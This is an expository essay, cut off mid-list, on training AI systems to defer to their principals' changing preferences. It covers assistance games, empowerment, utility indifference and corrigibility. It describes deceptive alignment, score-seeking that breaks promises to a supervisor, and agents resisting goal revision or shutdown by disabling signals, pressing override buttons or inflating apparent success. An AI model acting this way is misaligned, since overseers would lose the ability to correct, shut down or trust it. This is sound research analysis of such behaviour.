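# Varying principals' preferences in training to separate deference from fixed values

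## Why constant preferences hide the difference between deference and fixed values

Most AI systems in use today act on behalf of a user, a business, or the company that built them. The person or organization that a system should serve is its *principal*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's public account of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

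A system can serve its principal well for two different reasons. It may show *deference*, which means acting on the principal's preferences because the principal holds them, so that its behaviour changes when they do. Or it may have *fixed values*, which some researchers call object-level values. These are goals of its own that match what the principal currently wants, but would stay the same if the principal wanted something else. A gardener who plants roses because the owner likes them and a gardener who plants them because he loves roses will produce the same garden as long as the owner wants roses. The difference will show only when the owner asks for something else, such as vegetables.

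Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the *reward*. One self-contained run of a task, with its reward added up at the end, is an *episode*. Deference is hard to train this way because reward depends on what the system does, and in ordinary training the two gardeners do the same thing.

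### The tie

Write o for the outcome of an episode, θ for the principal's preferences, and u(o, θ) for how good that outcome is by those preferences. Suppose for now that the grader makes no mistakes, so the reward is exactly u(o, θ). Take two equally skilled systems:

- System D looks at the principal's current preferences θ and picks the actions that maximise the expected value of u(o, θ).
- System F always picks the actions that maximise the expected value of u(o, θ0), where θ0 is one particular set of preferences.

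If θ = θ0 in every training episode, D and F maximise the same function, so they have the same best actions and the same expected reward in every episode. More training of the same kind cannot create a difference in reward, so reward alone does not select for D over F.

D can at best tie with F here, and unlike F, it has to find out what θ is. If that takes effort or D sometimes gets θ wrong, D gets slightly less reward than F, and training tends to favor fixed values.

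Preferences can also change without separating deference from fixed values. If a principal goes from slightly preferring tea to strongly preferring it, the deferential system and the one with fixed values both still serve tea. Separating them requires a *distinguishing episode*, in which two candidate goals recommend different actions and only one of them earns full reward.

Experiments with small agents show what can happen when training contains no such episodes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They always put the coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore paid the same. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the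 end of the level. The authors call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the different reward that the agent appears to pursue in new surroundings the behavioural objective. (Random coins in as few as 2% of training levels already helped a great deal.)

Reward does not always decide which goal a system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which one emerges depends on chance and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues found such a bias in another experiment. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time,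 although the training reward had never favoured colour over shape. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, also attributes the outcome of such ties to inductive bias, and calls predicting it "more an art than a science".

When deference and fixed values fit the training data equally well, an agent can also learn to follow too much. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it learned to copy a partner bot that always took the correct route. The researchers then swapped in a bot that took a wrong route. The agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, calls this kind of behaviour "unsurprising", because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.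 Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the correct order had therefore meant taking the same route.

### Holding an objective and pointing to one

The distinction between deference and fixed values has a direct ancestor in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their subject is a trained network that itself searches for plans scoring well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among networks, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. In slightly simplified notation, training picks parameters w to maximise

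E[O_base(π_w)], where π_w is the behaviour that best serves O_mesa.

The mesa-objective enters only through the behaviour π_w. Two networks with different objectives and the same behaviour are interchangeable as far as selection goes.

This holds even when the training data contain enough information to tell the objectives apart. In an example from the same paper, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. Yet a network whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training favors neither. Similarly, training data might contain plenty of evidence that the principal's preferences are only preferences and could change. But if they never change during training, a network can learn this and still earn no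 extra reward by acting on it.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that after long training on diverse tasks, a network must have taken in the base objective, and they distinguish three ways this can happen. Under *internalisation*, training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the base objective. Under *corrigible alignment*, the network models the base objective in its knowledge of the world, and its own objective comes to "point to" that model. Under *deceptive alignment*, the network also builds this model but keeps a different objective, and performs well in training only to avoid modification.

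When preferences are constant, internalisation amounts to fixed values for θ0. The term *pointer* comes from corrigible alignment, and here it means a learned goal that refers to the principal's preferences, whatever they are, instead of listing their content. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) instead aims the pointer at the base objective, and notes that this need not be what the programmers intended. A network aimed at whatever the grader rewards would therefore count as corrigibly aligned in that paper's sense, though it defers to nobody. A later post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, accordingly divides the category into robust pointers and pointers aimed at a proxy that can diverge from the real objective.

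Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect either a pointer to the objective or an internalised copy of it. A pointer can be compact, because the network can look up the content of the objective in its surroundings instead of storing all of it. But looking it up takes computation in every run, so any pressure towards speed favours internalisation. A network also cannot point to a model of the objective before it has one, and by then it may already be in a position to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative, but it gives some reason to doubt that training with constant preferences will produce a pointer. If the principal only ever wants one simple thing, storing it takes up little room, so a pointer saves little space and still requires extra computation in every run.

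### An example with A, B and C

Suppose a principal wants item A in 90 of 100 episodes and item B in the other 10, and says which at the start of each episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering the wanted item and 0 for anything else.

A system with fixed values for A always delivers A and averages 0.9. A system with a *stored set* has a collection of fixed values learned in training and a rule for choosing among them from cues in the situation. Here the set is {A, B}, and the rule might be "B if the request mentions B, otherwise A". This system averages 1, as do a pointer and a system engaged in *score-seeking*, which means aiming at the reward or the grader's approval rather than the principal's preferences.

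| System | Average over the 100 episodes | Principal asks for C, grader pays for C | Principal asks for B, grader pays for A by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values for A | 0.9 | delivers A | delivers A |
| Stored set {A, B} | 1 | delivers A or B | delivers B |
| Pointer | 1 | delivers C | delivers B |
| Score-seeker | 1 | delivers C | delivers A |

If the principal had wanted A all 100 times, every system in the table would average 1. With the ten B episodes, the system with fixed values for A averages 0.1 less than the others. It would take an experiment to find out whether that gap is enough to dislodge the fixed values in practice. The B episodes do not distinguish among the other three systems.

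A request for C, which never came up in training, separates the pointer from the stored set, provided the system is able to fetch C. Shah and colleagues include this condition in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, because if a system lacks the skill for the intended goal, its failure is not evidence about its aims. Once C enters training, a stored set {A, B, C} also scores 1, so the tester needs a new preference, D. The informative test therefore uses a *held-out preference*, one that the developers have kept out of training.

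Stored sets are plausible. Kokotajlo discusses "if-else compromises", in which an AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal otherwise, and gives 80% credence that they would feature prominently in the goals of the hypothetical advanced system in his forecast. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward function, an AI with one motivation for each kind could earn the maximum reward, so the reward would not favor a more general goal.

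The score-seeker is harder to catch. A new preference does not expose it, because it delivers C as long as the grader rewards C. It departs from the pointer only where score and preference differ, as in the last column of the table. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, constructed such cases using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. They further trained two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late checkpoint, the copy that had read that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With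 an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these numbers are poor evidence about the o3 that the public used. They do show that score-seeking can grow during ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper also concludes that widening the range of training situations, the usual fix for a wrongly learned goal, may fail against score-seeking, because a system that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward in all of them. This conclusion bears on every design for varying preferences.

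### When people change their minds, or were misread

The difference between deference and fixed values would matter little if principals' preferences never changed and developers knew them exactly. It matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. If a principal wants A during training but later stops wanting it, a deferential system will switch to what the principal now wants, while a system with fixed values for A will go on competently delivering A.

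The case is more awkward when developers misread the principal's preferences. They have only an estimate of θ, and the reward reflects that estimate. A system that learns the estimate as a fixed value also learns its errors. A pointer could in principle recover once the principal objects, but training on a misreading works against pointers from the start. Suppose the principal in the example actually wants B in 20 episodes, but the grader has recorded only 10 of them and rewards A in the other 10. The pointer delivers B in those 10, gets no reward for it, and averages 0.9, while a score-seeker that anticipates the mistake still averages 1. Højmark and colleagues make the same point more generally, that training pushes directly against the intended action where the grader's judgement departs from what the developer intended.

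Developers plan for both problems. Askell and colleagues write that training is "still far from perfect", so a model may turn out to have mistaken views that people need to be able to correct. They also expect parts of their January 2026 document to look misguided later, and intend to revise it. A model that had learned the document purely as fixed values would have no reason of its own to follow the revision.

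They do not ask for pure deference either. They say that supporting oversight is different from blind obedience, and they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes a similar mixture, in which models should understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". This mixture is attractive because a system that only defers is no better than whoever it defers to. But it also makes deference and fixed values harder to tell apart. While the principal's preferences stay constant, good behaviour doesn't show how much of it comes from deference and how much from values that would persist if the principal's preferences changed.

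Three training designs try to add the episodes that constant preferences leave out, in which deference and fixed values lead to different behavior. One gives the principal a different goal in each episode, so that no single fixed goal earns full reward throughout. Another changes the principal's preferences partway through an episode, after the system has begun to act on the earlier ones. The third, used with language models, puts a description of the values to serve in the model's instructions and trains the model to act on whichever values are described there.

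## Giving the principal a different goal in each episode

In the example with items A and B, the principal's goal varied between episodes, but the principal announced it at the start of each one. Most research on this design sets a harder task, in which only the principal knows the goal and the assistant has to work it out by watching. Training repeats the same steps many times:

1. Sample a goal from a collection of training goals.
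2. Show the goal to the principal but not to the assistant.
3. Let both of them act in a shared environment until the episode ends.
4. Give both the same reward, based on how well the outcome fits the principal's goal.
5. Adjust the assistant's parameters, erase its memory of the episode, and start again with a new goal.

The assistant's memory is erased between episodes, so everything it knows about the current goal has to come from the current episode. Its parameters carry over, but they have to work for every goal in the collection. Training takes a huge number of episodes, so another AI agent or a simulated person usually plays the principal.

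### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
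- a set Θ of possible preferences θ
- a reward R(s, a_P, a_A; θ), which principal and assistant both receive at every step
- a probability distribution P0 over starting states and preferences, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Chance draws a starting state and a θ from P0. The principal sees θ and the assistant does not. Both then try to maximise

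E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_P,t, a_A,t; θ)].

In this version θ stays the same until the game ends, so it leaves out principals who change their minds partway through.

The assistant's payoff depends on θ, which it cannot see, so the assistant has a reason to learn θ and the principal has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its *belief*, the probability it gives to each possible θ.

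They illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the principal and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The principal makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the principal makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the assistant starts by thinking all values of θ equally likely. On seeing two staples, the assistant concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Its best choice is to act as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, which are then worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

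A principal with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, it would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the assistant would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to this principal, whereas it would respond to one of each with a mixed batch worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the principal therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to signal its preference more clearly.

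Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why the assistant should not copy the principal's wants. A robot can learn from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Their game instead defines the robot's one permanent objective as a pointer to the human's reward. The robot tries to maximise that reward, and gets better at this as it learns what the reward is.

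The definition determines what counts as good play, but not what a trained network ends up aiming at. If Θ has only two members, a network that uses a stored set of preferences can play as well as one that uses a pointer to the principal's preferences, as happened with items A and B. Even an ideal reasoner has a similar limit, because it gives zero probability to any preference outside Θ, and no evidence can raise that probability.

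### An assistant trained on two goals

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained neural networks in this way. A principal and an assistant moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing ten objects of two classes. Only the principal could see which class was the target. Either agent could collect an object by moving onto its cell, and both then received +1 if the object belonged to the target class and −1 otherwise. Episodes lasted ten steps. The agents could not send messages, so the principal could inform the assistant only by how it moved.

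The assistant's recurrent network carried information from one step to the next, so the assistant could use what the principal had done earlier in the episode. Training ran for 150,000 updates of 100 episodes each, or 15 million episodes in total. The researchers then tested ten trained pairs on 100 new arrangements of objects. They ran the experiment once with no penalty for moving and once with a penalty of 0.4 each time the principal moved.

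| Assistant | Joint reward, free movement | Assistant's share | Joint reward, principal's movement penalised | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the target class | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Has to infer it, with memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Has to infer it, without memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| None (principal alone) | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

Without a penalty for movement, the assistant with memory closed two-thirds of the performance gap between a principal working alone and a pair in which both knew the target. With the penalty, the assistant did nearly all of the collecting. The principal sometimes conveyed the target by staying still.

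When movement was free, the assistant without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected an object. It could see the principal's current position but could not recall where the principal had been or what it had picked up. If both classes are equally likely to be the target, an unknown object is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average, so the assistant gains nothing by collecting it. When movement was penalised, the assistant did collect some objects, perhaps because the pair had learned to use the principal's current position as a signal. The comparison shows that the successful assistant relied on the principal's earlier behaviour, which rules out a single fixed goal.

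In other versions, the assistant learned to seek information. When Woodward and colleagues let each agent see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant stayed close to the principal until the principal made a move that indicated its goal. In a tiny environment with one object, the assistant learned to move into the principal's view, and the principal responded by stepping towards the object only if the object was worth collecting.

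The researchers also replaced the trained principal with people. Ten participants played a version with lemons and plums, in which the assistant saw only images of the grid. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while assistants paired with the principals from their own training reached 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, the human pairs averaged 4.7.

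Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to co-adaptation, meaning each assistant had adapted to its training partner's particular signals. In the version with limited views, for example, a trained pair tended to open every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction varied from pair to pair.

### Two fruits, two stored values

The test arrangements were new, but the two target classes were the same as in training. A stored set {lemons, plums}, with the rule "collect whichever fruit the principal goes for", explains the high scores, the failure without memory and the transfer to people. It also explains the 12% of games with the wrong fruit, in which the assistant would have picked the wrong entry from the set. But an assistant with a pointer could make the same mistake by misreading the principal, so the errors don't favour either explanation.

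A third fruit, like item C in the earlier example, would have separated them. A human principal could have taken part in such a test, but the trained principal could not, because it received its goal as a code that could represent only two classes.

Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, used four goals. Their helper watched the opening steps of four episodes in which an agent headed for one of four targets. In a new layout, it then decided whether to open a shortcut through a wall, which carried a small cost. The average return was −4.82 for a helper that couldn't watch the agent beforehand, −4.66 for one that could, and −4.48 for one that knew the goal. (Training the helper first to predict the agent's actions brought the result to −4.59.)

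Keurulainen and colleagues also found that the network summarised each agent's behaviour in two numbers, which clustered by the agent's goal. A stored set of four values would produce four clusters, but a pointer could too, because it also needs some internal record of the agent's goal. The clusters therefore don't distinguish between the two, and the researchers did not test a fifth goal.

### More goals than an assistant could memorise

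*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) expanded the space of goals from a handful to more than 10^400. Its environment is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The principal and the assistant build a house together, but only the principal sees the blueprint. θ is the whole blueprint, which specifies one of ten block types (including air) for every location in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Both players receive +1 for each correct block that either places or removes, and −1 for each incorrect one.

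Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that built 0% of the house, and the best of many variants built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the problem is that an assistant that can't yet predict the house gets most blocks wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to build little or nothing. One fix they tried was rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Unlike a joint reward, this might let the assistant gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself, which they warn could be dangerous.

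Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on it. From the history h of the episode, a network estimates the probability of each block type at each location, which amounts to a belief p(θ | h). It also predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure then simulates possible sequences of moves by both players and scores them by their expected reward,

Σ_θ R(s, a_P, a_A; θ) p(θ | h).

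Afterwards, training adjusts the network to match the true blueprint, the human's actual moves and the choices that the search found best.

A simulated human working alone completed 71% of a house with 200 building actions. Together, the human and the assistant completed 80% with 158 human actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. A version of the assistant without memory built none of it. In a study with 16 people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that after they corrected the assistant by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other incorrect ones.

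All of the test houses were held out from training, so a stored list of complete houses can't explain the assistant's success on them. This is much better evidence of a general ability to follow the principal than two fruits could provide. Laidlaw and colleagues don't say how many houses the training set contained. Training ran for 500 rounds, with 256 copies of the game advancing 64 steps in each, so the assistant can't have seen more houses than the total of about 8.2 million steps. It probably saw far fewer, since an episode could last 1,500 steps.

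This evidence is still limited to houses, which have a lot in common, and the training and test sets came from the same collection. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that some useful work, such as digging a foundation, takes very little knowledge of the goal. A stored set of preferences could also cover parts of buildings, such as finished walls and roofs, instead of whole buildings, with a rule for deciding where to put the parts. A harder test would use a principal who wanted something other than a house, such as a bridge or a cleared field.

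There are also signs that memorising goals was a risk. The part of the network that predicts the blueprint tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for changing its earlier predictions too much. Without that penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap.

The algorithm gives a further reason for caution. The search procedure maximises reward according to the predicted blueprint, so the designers partly built the pointer in by hand. Yet the assistant did just as well when they switched the search off at test time and let the network choose its moves directly. The network doesn't have to use the predicted blueprint when it acts without the search, so its good performance doesn't show what it is aiming at.

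Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same design could train language models. One model would play a user with a task drawn from a large collection of written descriptions, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but it would also face the problem of co-adaptation. In Minecraft, the worst assistants had trained with simulated humans that played close to optimally, which real people don't do. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models. Using a larger model as the simulated user produced better assistants if that model had learned from real people's messages, but brought no significant gain if it had only been told to play a user.

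### When a willing assistant guesses wrong

An assistant can have the right objective and still ignore its principal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. They calculate the robot's behaviour instead of training it, so the two goals aren't divided into training and held-out sets.

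Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side. Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants shape 1 and puts a block at the side. An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that people act as they would if they were alone. It reasons that someone building shape 1 would certainly have made this move, while someone building shape 2 would have made it half the time. If b is the probability it gave to shape 1 beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives

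b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the result is 0.4. The robot still treats shape 2 as more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes shape 2, which is the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes shape 2. Whenever b is below 1/3, the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does.

The robot can solve this by treating the person's move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted shape 2 could have shown it by building upwards, so building at the side must mean shape 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, without any loss to the person, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

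Experiments are hard to interpret when an assistant keeps serving the goal that was most common in training. The assistant may hold that goal as a fixed value, or it may defer to its principal but expect too strongly that the principal wants it. Training on an uneven mix of goals could produce either.

Other recent systems differ in where their candidate goals come from. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) is given a list of candidates and never considers a goal outside it. For each candidate, a language model predicts what the human would do and compares this with what the human has done. *MindZero* (2026) removes the fixed list by having the assistant guess which coloured blocks a person wants to assemble, but this makes timing harder. The assistant is of little use if it waits too long, and it may lose a lot if it commits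 too early and helps towards the wrong goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises assistants that learn to correct a person's actions without identifying the task, because their abilities typically depend on the actions they saw in training and they may struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

### Rewarding control instead of inferring a goal

Another line of research avoids goal inference altogether. It rewards the assistant for increasing the principal's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the principal's actions influence what happens later. Someone in a locked room has less of it than someone in the same room with a key. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines it by the mutual information

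I(a_P; s⁺ | s),

which measures how much the principal's current action a_P reveals about a future state s⁺. It is zero if the future turns out the same whatever the principal does. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted sum of this quantity over time. The reward contains no θ, so the assistant needs no list of possible goals.

A theorem in the same paper connects control with getting what one wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

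√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the principal's average reward),

where β measures how reliably the principal chooses better actions over worse ones. High empowerment thus guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof assumes that the principal could eventually reach any state and that the possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The guarantee is an average over those possible goals, so it promises nothing to a principal with one in particular.

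In experiments with simulated humans in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the empowerment-based assistant scored 91 in a cramped layout, compared with 39 for a method that inferred the human's reward and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. In another layout, it joined the human in filling an empty pot even though another pot was nearly full. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. In a study, 18 participants preferred the empowering assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

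But the goal that this approach leaves out matters. Suppose a person has one button for lemons and one for plums, and an assistant rewires them so that the lemon button delivers plums and the plum button delivers lemons. The person's choice still completely determines the outcome, so the mutual information between the two is unchanged, even though the person no longer gets the fruit they chose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) derives a formal limit for objectives that stay the same under any relabeling of which goal goes with which outcome, and applies it to this line of work.

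Giving one person more control can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small grid environments and trained assistants to empower only the user. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the environments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes maximising a fair aggregate of many people's power instead.

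Even with a single principal, empowerment is different from deference. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which will leave them fewer choices of holiday. A deferential assistant would help because the family wants a child, but an assistant that only maximises the family's options would have a reason to hinder them. That assistant has a fixed value, the principal's control over the future, even when the principal would rather give some of that control up.

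## Changing the principal's preferences partway through an episode

Even when every episode has its own goal, an assistant can treat that goal as fixed once it has identified it. Suppose the principal asks for item A. One assistant adopts A as its goal until the episode ends and ignores anything the principal says later, while another keeps checking what the principal wants. If the principal still wants A, both deliver it and earn full reward. They behave differently only if the principal switches to B after they have set off. This mid-episode switch is a *preference revision*.

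Revising the principal's preferences partway through an episode can also give the assistant an incentive to resist the change. Unlike an assistant that is just starting, it has a plan to lose, along with some half-finished work and the prospect of a reward for completing it. If the new goal is harder, or the work so far is useless for it, the change reduces the assistant's reward. The assistant may also be able to prevent the change, perhaps by disabling the channel through which the principal would announce it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses the word *corrigible* for a system that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist them. Depending on how reward is assigned when the preferences change, training with revisions can teach resistance as easily as deference.

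### Paying the agent for the change

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 100 under its current goal and only 40 if the principal revises that goal. Blocking the revision would reduce its reward by 5. The agent expects 95 from resisting and 40 from accepting, so it resists. If it expected 130 from the new goal instead, it would have a reason to bring the change about, for instance by persuading the principal to want something easier.

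*Compensation* is an added reward term that leaves the agent no better or worse off when its goal changes. If the agent expects a reward of 100 under its current goal and 40 under the new one, the compensation is 100 − 40 = 60. Accepting the change is then worth 40 + 60 = 100, while resisting is worth 95, so the agent accepts. For an easier goal worth 130, the compensation would be −30, which removes the agent's reason to seek the change.

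An informal proposal from 2023 builds this into actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions. Another part, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come, and training uses its predictions to judge the actor's choices. The proposal has three parts:

1. Give both the actor and the critic a vector g, a list of numbers that represents the current goal.
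2. Change g several times during training, while the model is still weak.
3. Add a baseline at each change, so that the change leaves the expected value where it was.

If V(s, g) is the critic's prediction in state s under goal g, a switch from g to g′ adds V(s, g) − V(s, g′), which is 60 in the example. An agent that is switched from maximizing paperclips to minimizing them gets credit for the paperclips it would have made, so any effort it spent protecting its old goal is wasted.

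The proposer worried that the agent might "pump value" out of the baselines. It can't if the critic's predictions are exact, because no switch changes the expected total. But it could gain from the critic's mistakes. If the critic estimates the old goal's prospects at 150 when they are really 100, a switch brings the agent 110 in compensation plus 40 from the new goal, for a total of 150. The agent would then have a reason to look more successful than it is just before a switch.

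A critic of the proposal objected that the agent would learn to accept changes only within the range of goals used in training, so that range would have to include human values. A very broad range would include them but give them a tiny probability, and making them probable would require developers to know most of what human values are. The proposer replied that no particular goal needs a high probability, as long as the goals are diverse enough that the simplest rule that fits them all is not to care about controlling one's goals. The critic then withdrew the objection as written, but still suspected that a similar one applied.

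The reply is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about which rule is simplest for a network to learn, and the proposal came with no experiment. The proposer also argued that frequent switching should train away any internal goal that resists change, because resistance loses reward. That would remove only resistance that appears during training. A network that is deceptively aligned, in the sense Hubinger and colleagues describe, would accept every switch in training and lose no reward.

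### Utility indifference

Compensation goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's solution was to change the AI's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, so that the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

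The method puts a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. For any given history up to that point, let U₁ be the average utility if the explosives go off and U₀ the average if they don't. In every world ω where they go off, the method replaces the utility u(ω) with

u(ω) − U₁ + U₀.

The average is now U₀ either way, so the probability of an explosion has no effect on what the AI does before X. The designers can make an explosion almost certain without giving the AI a reason to prevent it. They need to be able to adjust u, but they don't need to understand it.

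Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the same method to changes of goal. A signal tells the agent to switch from utility function u to v. It passes through a random process that almost always lets it through, but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

where u → v means that the change went through and u → u means that it was blocked. In the example, the middle term subtracts 40 and the last term adds 100. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe this as a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as if it did not expect the change.

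The random process matters because real revisions carry information. Suppose the old goal will turn out to be worth 160 or 40 with equal probability, so it is worth 100 on average. If the agent can make a revision arrive whenever the value would be 40, the only cases without a revision are those worth 160. Compensation based on those cases brings the agent up to 160 every time, even though the old goal is still worth 100 on average. The agent can't do this if revisions are blocked at random, independently of everything else.

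An agent that is indifferent to being changed also has no reason to maintain the means of changing it. Armstrong notes that it might dismantle a shutdown button if it needs the raw materials. It might also build other agents that lack the mechanism for updating values.

Another weakness, which bears directly on deference, is that a compensated agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Suppose the principal wants A this morning and has already said that they will need B in the afternoon. The agent would use up all the materials for B to make A slightly better, because the compensation makes up for any loss in what it can expect from v. An assistant that cared about its principal's preferences would save the materials. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires such sacrifices, and that they may be undesirable.

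Uncertainty about values doesn't remove the incentive to avoid a change either. In an example from the same 2015 paper, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or causing deaths is the right thing to do. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Without asking which is right, it would cause three deaths, which it values at ½ × 3 = 1.5. It predicts that if it asks, it will be told that cake is right and will bake one cake, worth 1. It therefore doesn't ask, which keeps its values unchanged because they depend on what it has been told. Armstrong's remedy requires an agent that knows how its values will change to have changed them already. An agent whose values point to what the principal actually prefers would meet this requirement here, because it would act on the answer it predicts without needing to hear it.

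In these papers, the designer writes the utility function directly, whereas in machine learning, compensation is only part of the reward. It can influence what a network learns without becoming one of its goals. An agent that has already learned A as a fixed value may not care about the 60 points it would get for giving A up.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

With compensation alone, accepting a revision and blocking it without any loss are both worth 100, so the agent has no reason to prefer accepting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) sets out a way to break this tie for almost any goal, treating shutdown as one kind of goal change. In its main example, an agent has to reach a target on a grid and must cross a tile that may send it a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. The designers want the agent to head straight for the target and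 shut down if asked. By default, it goes straight to the target but refuses any request. If it isn't allowed to refuse, it makes a detour to press the button. If shutting down earns a reward, it keeps returning to the tile until it gets a request.

Hudson's transformation changes the agent's goal in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Each action a comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any revision that arrives during the action, and a₁ accepts it.
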